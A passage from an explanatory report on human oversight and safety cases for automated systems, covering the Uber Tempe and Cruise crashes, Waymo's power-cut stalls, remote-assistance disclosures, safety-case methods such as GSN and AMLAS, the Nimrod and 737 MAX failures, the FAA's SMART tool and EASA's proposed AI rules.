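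A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no collision. A car that stops safely in front of a fire station adds nothing to the injury count, even if it delays a fire engine.

### Tempe, 2018: a safety driver who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report, reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

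| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her earlier movement at each change | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
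| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's self-driving car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had trained the safety driver to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, and its design depended on her doing so. Its engineers made the software delay emergency braking for one second because they feared false alarms. They expected her to act during that delay, but the software did not alert her when it began.

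The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. That leaves little margin, since drivers in the simulator experiments took 2.72 seconds on average, usually with an alert.

The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the moving time looking down. But it also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. Three of the company's decisions had removed protection:

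- **The second person.** About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road and gave the remaining driver the extra job of logging events on a tablet.
- **The car's own emergency braking.** Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted system while its software was driving, because the two could interfere. In Volvo's simulations that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.
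- **Checks on the drivers.** A camera recorded each driver, but managers seldom watched the video. In the 11 months before the crash they had still found 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance. The fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. These records did not show whether drivers were watching the road, because distracted and attentive drivers have the same record until the software makes a serious error. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each vehicle and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

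### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved without asking

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet.

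Cruise had remote assistants who could advise a car in difficulty, but the software did not need anyone's approval to move the car after a collision. A person who looked at the cameras might have seen that the pedestrian was under the car. Since a stationary car can wait, Cruise could have made it stay still until someone had checked around it.

A second failure of oversight followed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left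 out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The case matters to anyone who uses crash statistics, because regulators depend on operators to describe what their cars did. From Cruise's first account, regulators would still have counted one injury crash, but they would not have learned about the behaviour that most needed correcting. An independent assessor should ask for the full recordings and logs of serious crashes as well as the company's summary.

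### San Francisco, 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the reply.

In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than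 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to come and move it. Besides holding up traffic, at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

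Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure". According to an analysis on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them could matter. If staff work through a queue that treats each car separately, they may first help a car that is still blocked by another.

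Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It also tells its cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added the confirmation step as a precaution in its early deployment.

If cars ask assistants for confirmation less often, the queue gets shorter, but some crossings lose a human check. Whether this is safe depends on how often assistants had told a car not to cross, which Waymo has not published. The company points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if none of those crossings led to a crash, the rule of three supports only the conclusion that the crash rate was below about one in 2,300 crossings. The total also does not separate crossings that a person confirmed from those the car made alone.

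### How many assistants a fleet needs

The power cut shows why average demand is a poor guide to staffing. For example, if 1,000 cars each needed one minute of help per hour, those 1,000 minutes of work would keep about 17 people busy. If demand rose tenfold, the work would require about 167 people.

Seventeen assistants would not be enough even on a normal day, because requests arrive unevenly. If requests come at random and vary in length as standard queueing formulas assume, cars would wait an average of 2.7 minutes. Adding three more assistants would cut the wait to about six seconds.

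Those 20 people could not cope with the surge, even though the service runs smoothly on a normal day. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car now needs help after every six minutes of driving, 120 moving cars produce 20 requests a minute, so only about 120 can be moving at once. Within an hour, the other 880 would be standing still, each waiting about 43 minutes for an answer.

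A company can prepare for a surge in requests by keeping trained staff on call, letting cars handle the most common question on their own, or withdrawing cars before the queue builds up. Each method needs its own test. A realistic drill would send ten times the usual number of requests to the staff on duty and measure both the waiting times and the share of wrong answers, since people rushing through a queue may approve requests too readily.

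### What companies disclose about remote staff

According to the Axios article *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and every assistant worked without a pause, each car could receive at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average. Actual use must be lower if cars normally get prompt answers.

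Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies for better figures in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey is a critic of the industry and the report argues for regulation, but its main findings come from the companies' own letters.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. These assistants, some of them in the Philippines, make up half of its remote workforce. They need a local driving licence but not an American one. At a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the assistants' location had played no part in the power-cut problems.

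The companies also differ in how long a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant:

| Company | Typical delay, one way (milliseconds) | Worst case given in the report |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

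Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance, where a fast response is usually less important. A car at 30 mph covers about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it. The same delay matters little when the car is waiting to cross a junction, although the assistant's picture of the traffic will be slightly out of date. The delays that caused trouble during the power cut lasted minutes.

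Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice, but the report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. One case does not establish how often this happens, but it shows that an assistant can introduce an error and that the software will not always catch it. Evaluations should therefore include both the assistants' miss rate and the rate at which they give wrong advice to a car that was behaving correctly.

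Driving licences and signal delays are easy to compare, but they do not measure how well remote staff do the job. The public figures do not include test results from training, the share of requests that staff answer wrongly or the longest waits for an answer. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic. After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance needs regulation.

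### Tesla's supervised and driverless services

Tesla's services involve all three supervisory jobs. Its "Full Self-Driving" feature requires the driver to watch the road constantly, which makes the owner a safety driver like the one in Tempe, usually without an employer's training. A low crash rate with this feature would partly reflect drivers who prevented crashes by taking over in time, so it could not support a claim about how safe the same software is with nobody at the wheel.

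Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Miles driven that way are not driverless in the sense that Waymo's 271.3 million are, because the employee could intervene. A fair comparison would use only miles with no employee on board, count the same outcomes as Waymo does, and compare them with those of human drivers on the same streets. It would also need many miles. By the rule of three, a million miles without a serious-injury crash would support only the claim that the rate is below three per million miles, which is about 14 times the human benchmark of 0.21 that Waymo uses.

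Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can also take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian standing near the bumper. Remote driving therefore requires evidence that isn't needed for remote assistance, including how long the delay is on a bad connection and what the car does if the link drops while a remote operator is steering. Tesla did not give Markey its average or worst-case delay.

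## Writing the safety case and having it reviewed independently

Exam grades, seeded-error tests and crash records each support part of a safety claim. A safety case joins them into one argument that someone else can check. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

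### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this agent, watched by one controller, is acceptably safe in this sector". Its writers split the claim into sub-claims that are easier to test, and keep splitting until test results or other evidence can support each one. They also state the context that defines the claim's terms (which sector, how much traffic, which version of the software) and list the assumptions they rely on without proving.

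The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a bridge between what a safety case's writers know or assume and what they want to show. Suppose the claim is that controllers catch at least 90% of an agent's unsafe instructions, and the evidence is that 29 controllers in a simulator each caught one. The test supports the claim only if the simulated instructions resemble real ones and the 29 controllers resemble the rest of the roster. A reviewer can dispute either point while accepting the test result. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template on AI and cyberattacks for attaching evidence to a claim with no argument in between.

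In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when a controller misses an obvious error in a live trial. Others cast doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the controllers may have caught every error because they were expecting errors. A defeater can also discredit the evidence, as when the person scoring the test knew which result the company wanted. Good authors write down every defeater they can think of, with any answer to it, and mark the unanswered ones as open.

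Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents a safety case as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the authors split a goal. Circles point to the evidence. Rounded boxes give the context, ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. The current version can also show challenges to any part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The diagram makes missing links easy to spot, but the reasoning can still be bad even when the diagram is tidy.

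### Methods for systems that learn

York researchers have also published two step-by-step methods for autonomous systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, such as the part of an agent that predicts climb rates. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the larger system. Each stage comes with a GSN template, so developers build the argument as they work.

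SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. Its eight stages run from describing the operating context to verifying the finished system, and one deals with what happens when the system leaves its operational design domain. The safety case for an air traffic agent should cover the human supervisor mainly under SACE, because whether she can take over a sector in a thunderstorm depends on staffing, displays and procedures as much as on the model.

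UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon. It lists the topics that a safety case has to address, and calls for independent assessment and for indicators that the developer keeps tracking after release. It sets no pass mark for crashes or miles driven. It mainly covers vehicles that need no human supervision, so anyone applying it to a supervised agent would have to add most of the material on whether the supervisor catches errors.

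Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases suit systems with precise specifications and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has neither. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt. An outside company may also update the model without telling the people who rely on it. Lee and colleagues propose a set of reusable templates, including one for updates. Their objection is strongest for language-model agents. It applies less to a rule-based agent such as Hawk, which has a readable specification even if its rules combine in unexpected ways.

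### A small case for a supervised air traffic agent

The invented agent from earlier sections, which gives one unsafe instruction per 1,000 hours, can show how the parts fit together. Its top claim might be that, in cruising traffic in one named sector with one licensed controller watching, no more than one unsafe instruction per 10,000 hours goes uncorrected. The context would define an unsafe instruction as one that leads to a loss of separation unless somebody corrects it. Four sub-claims would support the top claim:

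- The agent gives no more than one unsafe instruction per 1,000 hours.
- The supervisor corrects at least 90% of unsafe instructions in time.
- When traffic or weather goes beyond the agent's design limits, the controller gets the sector back in a state she can manage.
- No new version of the agent enters service until fresh evidence supports the other three claims.

Authors often mention the supervisor only as a "mitigation" listed beside each of the agent's faults. A reader then sees "human oversight" many times but no figure for how often the supervisor catches those faults. If the supervisor has her own branch of the safety case, authors have to state that figure and support it.

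| Sub-claim about the supervisor | Evidence that would support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| She has enough time | A time budget for each type of error, using crew and radio times from the control room's logs | The budget assumes a descent, but controllers often choose a turn |
| She can see the error | A trace of which sensors feed the agent and which feed her display | Both depend on the same transponder height |
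| She notices it and corrects it | A seeded-error test in which 29 controllers from the ordinary roster each meet one unexpected error and none misses it | The participants were more alert than on a normal shift |
| She can still do so at the end of a shift and years later | Results from nights and long shifts, and a new test every six months | Her skills fade between tests |
| Her interventions create no new danger | A count of needless overrides in the same trials, and of what followed them | Simulated crews adapt to a change of plan more easily than real ones |

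If a reviewer thinks each of these five sub-claims is 95% likely to be true, and her doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. When the top claim depends on every sub-claim, adding more of them gives it more ways to fail, even though the case looks more thorough.

One doubt can be enough to undermine a safety case. Suppose all 29 controllers catch their error, but the test left out errors caused by false height data that the controllers also see. In the earlier example, including these errors raised the miss rate from 5% to 14.5%. The test result would still be correct, but the claim of a 90% catch rate would be false. The authors could give controllers a separate source of height data and test again, improve the agent until it gives no more than one unsafe instruction per 1,450 hours, or settle for a weaker top claim.

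### The assurance case for Bluebird's simulator

In January 2026 Keane and colleagues published an outline of an assurance case for BluebirdDT, the digital twin in which Hawk and Falcon took their exams. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can argue for other qualities. Their goal claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing AI agents. They left safety out because nobody controls real traffic with the twin.

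Eleven main claims, in four groups, support the goal. Two concern the incoming data, three the virtual airspace, three the prediction of flight paths, and three the connection with the agents. Each group depends on the previous one being sound. Every later check could therefore miss an error in the radar records, because those checks compare the twin with the records.

Keane and colleagues work through two claims in detail. One is that GPT-5, a language model, can write practice scenarios that match a request. For traffic with no conflicts, they varied the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, along with other features, and averaged the results over ten invented sectors. They set the pass mark at 100%, which GPT-5 could have missed but reached after an automatic check pointed out its mistakes.

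The other claim is that the twin reproduces the spread of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. On one measure, the simulated times to the bottom of the descent would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the real ones. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold for failure here, and start from whether the distributions look alike and whether the model is improving. A difference of 32 seconds may be harmless in training but too large for judging a tight crossing. Until somebody sets a limit for each use, no result could show that the accuracy is insufficient.

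The written context helps a reviewer find the gaps. The flight-path model was trained on traffic from July to September 2019, so a reviewer would want to know whether those flights represent winter traffic today. The data leave out emergencies and military and police aircraft, and the twin cannot yet represent holding patterns or instructions that take effect only at a later point.

Keane and colleagues call their safety case a map of the evidence they still have to produce, and they do not claim that the twin has passed. They claim that data pass correctly between agent and twin, that the twin can measure an agent's performance, and that agents can explain their plans. They do not claim that any agent is safe, and all three claims could be true of Hawk, which failed the Safety part of its exam. Keane and colleagues also leave open whether one case for the twin can serve every agent, since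 a twin and an agent may behave in unexpected ways together. The case has no branch on whether a controller would notice an agent's error, so anyone who wants to put a Bluebird agent in a control room would need to write one.

### Do authors argue towards approval?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel touching a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had missed this danger in the safety case it had recently written for the Nimrod.

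The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the fault. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the work as paperwork. When BAE handed the safety case over, about 40% of the hazards it had listed were still open. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, endorsed work it had not properly checked.

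Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the problem goes beyond one bad case. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" to encourage this, though Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence was among the authorities that considered risk cases and rejected them. Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases for the most capable AI models would harm the writers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

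Feakins and colleagues at York reply that these criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. They share the worry about "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision already taken, and they think recent work on frontier AI risks repeating the mistake. Much of that work is meant to show that a finished model does nothing dangerous in tests. They say the case should instead begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. It should record each hazard, what the developers did to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the remaining risk. They compare this with aerospace, where confidence in an engine comes from decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

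Their reply fits the Nimrod well, since BAE wrote its case decades after the aircraft's design. But a team that starts early still wants a favourable answer. After recording its decisions for five years, it has more evidence to show a reviewer, but it also has five more years of work that it wants to see approved. The York paper illustrates its method with an outline for a frontier model but does not test whether the method finds hazards that other methods miss.

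In practice, an air traffic company that buys a language model also cannot describe how the developer chose the training data or which problems the developer fixed during development. Keane and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with GPT-5. They assume that its training has been documented and verified well enough elsewhere, but nobody on the project can check this. The assumption does little harm when the model writes practice scenarios, because controllers can inspect the results. In a safety case for an agent that directs aircraft, it would leave a serious doubt unresolved.

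Recording defeaters answers part of Leveson's objection, if someone has a reason to look for them. A company could assign a second team to find flaws in the case, and judge that team by what it finds. It could also test its reviewers as it tests its supervisors, by planting a few errors in a draft, such as a miscalculated sample size or test results from an older version of the agent, and counting how many the reviewers report. If they miss half of the planted errors, their approval is weak evidence that the rest of the case is sound.

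### How independent the reviewer is

An independent assessor neither built the system nor gains from its approval. Few reviewers meet that description completely.

| Reviewer | Advantage | Weakness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the system and can see everything | Shares the company's goals and managers | Can delay a release if managers allow it |
| Paid auditor | Comes from outside and has seen other companies' work | The company sets the scope and may hire someone else next time | Can refuse to endorse the case |
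| Regulator | Has legal authority and no stake in sales | May lack staff with the right expertise, and depends on what the company submits | Can refuse or withdraw approval |
| Accident investigator | Can obtain records and has no approval of its own to defend | Usually arrives after people have been hurt | Often only recommends |

Lee and colleagues point out that developers use a safety case to show that they considered the risks, regulators check it before approval, and auditors use it to hold the owner to account from one version to the next. They also suggest a shared registry of approved cases, which would let auditors see what changed between versions.

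Reviewers also need access to raw data, because an outsider who sees only a summary can miss what an internal engineer would find in the logs within an hour. Before relying on a review, a reader should find out who chose the reviewer, whether the reviewer had that access, and whether the contract allowed publication without the company's consent.

Investigators often find what other reviewers missed. In January 2025, a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, there had been 85 similar near misses there in the preceding years, and the FAA's Safety Management System, its own procedure for finding hazards, failed to recognise the risk. In a Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcript (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford reports on the agency's progress with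 35 recommendations after the crash. The NTSB, which investigated, cannot order the FAA to adopt its recommendations, so progress depends on the FAA itself and on pressure from Congress.

### Waymo's outside audits

Waymo set out its approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top-level claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving and the operation of the service. Waymo later commissioned outside audits of its safety case and remote assistance programmes.

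The company has announced the audits, but it does not appear to have published the full reports or the safety case. Outsiders therefore know which programmes the auditors examined, but not how many records they sampled, what faults they found or which remain unresolved.

An audit of a programme usually checks that a company has suitable procedures and follows them. For remote assistance, it could confirm that staff receive training and that managers review mistakes. This is useful evidence beyond the company's own claims, but it does not measure the share of requests that assistants answer wrongly. It also would not necessarily reveal that a surge in requests could overwhelm them, as one did in the San Francisco power cut. To find out, an auditor would have to run a seeded-error test or a surge drill.

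Waymo could make the audits much more informative without revealing trade secrets by publishing the audit criteria, the sample sizes, and the number and severity of the findings. For now, its crash record is stronger public evidence than the audits, because outsiders can check much of it.

### The FAA's SMART tool

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) plans the flow of traffic and does not separate aircraft. The FAA began using it in a limited mode around Washington on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend ways to avoid it (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). The FAA says its staff review every recommendation, and managers at each facility can accept or decline SMART's scheduling suggestions. The tool lets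 staff consider changes hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA plans to use SMART first to reschedule flights after bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure. Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year contract to supply it in June. On this description, SMART is not an agent in the sense used here, because it only recommends actions for people to take. It resembles EASA's Level 1B, although the FAA does not use that scale.

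SMART could still contribute to an accident. Suppose it predicts that a storm will clear by four o'clock and recommends sending 20 extra flights through one sector. If the storm stays, the controllers there have too much traffic and too little room. The person who reviewed the plan had hours to think, compared with 25 seconds for the controller in the earlier example. But the extra time helps only if she has some way to tell that the forecast is wrong.

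There is little public evidence that the tool is safe. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked Duffy and Bedford to pause its use, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). The members said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, its formal record of hazards and how it controls them, and whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it. They requested answers by 19 October, and the FAA does not appear to have published any.

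Critics also object to how the agency introduced the tool. Don Beyer said on launch day he had learned that controllers had no part in designing it and no training on it. He wanted the FAA to suspend it until controllers had given feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it was safe. The other lawmakers wrote that, according to several unnamed sources, frontline staff had a few days' notice or none. Beyer later spoke with Bedford, which eased some of his worries, but he still signed the October letter.

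Duffy replied, according to Shepardson, that SMART is essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers will always control the airspace. Bedford expects better tools to produce better decisions. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* reports that he supports using SMART to reduce stress on controllers by smoothing out traffic peaks within each hour. These are reasonable grounds for expecting SMART to pose less risk than an agent that directs aircraft, and smoother traffic might even make the airspace safer. But these descriptions of the design do not show how often the recommendations are wrong or how often reviewers notice. The FAA may have tested the tool, but without published reports, nobody outside the agency can check.

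Outside checking is more important because the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service and carries out its own risk assessments. The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which the FAA created in 2005 in its separate safety branch, sets standards, audits compliance and has to approve how the operators control the most serious risks. But both branches answer to the administrator, who has publicly promoted SMART. In Britain, a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates NATS. The lawmakers asked whether the Air Traffic Organization had decided to put SMART into service or whether the Department of Transportation had directed the launch date. If the department set the date, the FAA's internal reviewers may have had little power to delay it.

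The letter describes a 90-day evaluation before any nationwide rollout. If the evaluation began at launch, it would end around 20 December. The lawmakers asked what would count as success. If the FAA chooses its measures after seeing the results, the evaluation will be open to the same criticism as the Nimrod case.

A seeded-error test, which mixes one flawed plan into each reviewer's normal work in a simulation, would be more informative about human oversight than the share of recommendations that staff accept. An acceptance rate of 98% could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

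## Getting approval in aviation

A finished safety case still has to satisfy a regulator. For aircraft software, regulators mainly accept records showing that developers identified the hazards, wrote requirements to control them and tested the code against those requirements. This works for software that people write line by line, but a trained neural network learns its behaviour from data, and regulators in Europe and the United States are still deciding what evidence to accept for it.

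### The conventional route

Most developers follow two industry documents, ARP4754B for aircraft systems as a whole and DO-178C for their software. Regulators accept both as a way to show that a design complies with the law, though neither is itself a law. DO-278A is a close counterpart to DO-178C for control-centre software.

The work begins with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. Thrust reversers, for example, redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If they open in flight, the aircraft may crash, so engineers rate that failure as catastrophic. The rating sets a target probability for the failure and a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how thoroughly the developer must check the software.

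| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | Below 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement in the code |
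| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Below 10⁻³ | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | None | 0 | Nothing |

Developers then trace each hazard down to the code. A system requirement might state that the reversers open only when both main wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. Programmers turn this into detailed software requirements, then into code, and testers check each requirement. Developers also trace the code back to the requirements and have to justify or remove any line that serves none, because it might do something nobody intended.

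At DAL A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The reverser rule has three conditions, so four tests are enough: one in which all three are true, and three in which only one is false, a different one each time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed reaction time

A hazard rating often depends on what engineers assume the crew will do. If pilots can easily correct a failure, engineers rate it as less severe, and the developer has to meet a less strict safety target. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed the danger of wrong assumptions about the crew.

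The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it. A committee of the US House of Representatives found an internal Boeing document in which the company put the typical reaction time at about 4 seconds and noted that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. A difference of a few seconds could therefore change the rating from major to catastrophic, which would have made the target of 10⁻⁵ ten thousand times stricter and ruled out a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause the failure.

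The NTSB faulted how Boeing had tested its assumption. Pilots in a simulator had dealt with the nose-down movement, but Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about unreliable speed and height, and the crews had to make sense of all this at once. The NTSB recommended in September 2019 that manufacturers account for every alert a failure would set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. As Neogi and colleagues reported, the industry still had no established best practice for this in 2025.

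MCAS was conventional software that did what its requirements specified, so more testing of the code would not have exposed the problem. An air traffic agent could win approval on a similar assumption if its developer rated a bad instruction as "major" because a controller would notice it within the 25 seconds available in the earlier example. That rating is only as good as the evidence that controllers would notice in time, which has to come from tests that include the other alarms and radio calls a real failure would bring.

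### Why learned systems fit badly

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first product, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, was a gap analysis explaining why developers could not rely on existing standards. In a later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee explained that conventional assurance depends on people being able to read a design and trace its code to requirements, which they cannot do with a machine-learning model.

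A network might estimate from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre of the runway. Its code is a short series of multiplications and additions, using numbers set during training, and almost any image makes the computer run nearly every line. A developer could therefore run almost every statement with a single test and learn almost nothing about how the network performs in rain. Its behaviour depends on the numbers, and nobody can identify which ones deal with rain.

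Requirements are also a problem, because nobody can fully specify what a runway centreline looks like in pixels. Engineers train a network for this reason, and the training data replaces many of the detailed requirements. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the data covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's guidance requires evidence that there are no safety gaps within the operational design domain, and suggests dividing that range of conditions into small cells and checking each. This evidence is hard to produce because the number of cells grows very quickly as variables are added. If ten variables, such as speed, height and wind, each have ten intervals, there are 10 billion combinations. Testing one per second would take 317 years, and a single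 test per cell is weak evidence about that cell.

Hawk's readable rules fit the conventional route much better, though its exam results cast doubt on whether they are the right rules.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, which range from tools that inform a person to agents that act while a person watches.

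An applicant first classifies the system by its authority and assesses its risks. More authority and more serious consequences call for more evidence. EASA told the training publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

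The AI assurance block covers the data and the model. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, keep training and test data independent, and test the model's performance and robustness. Once the system is in service, its operator has to track its performance and look for deviations.

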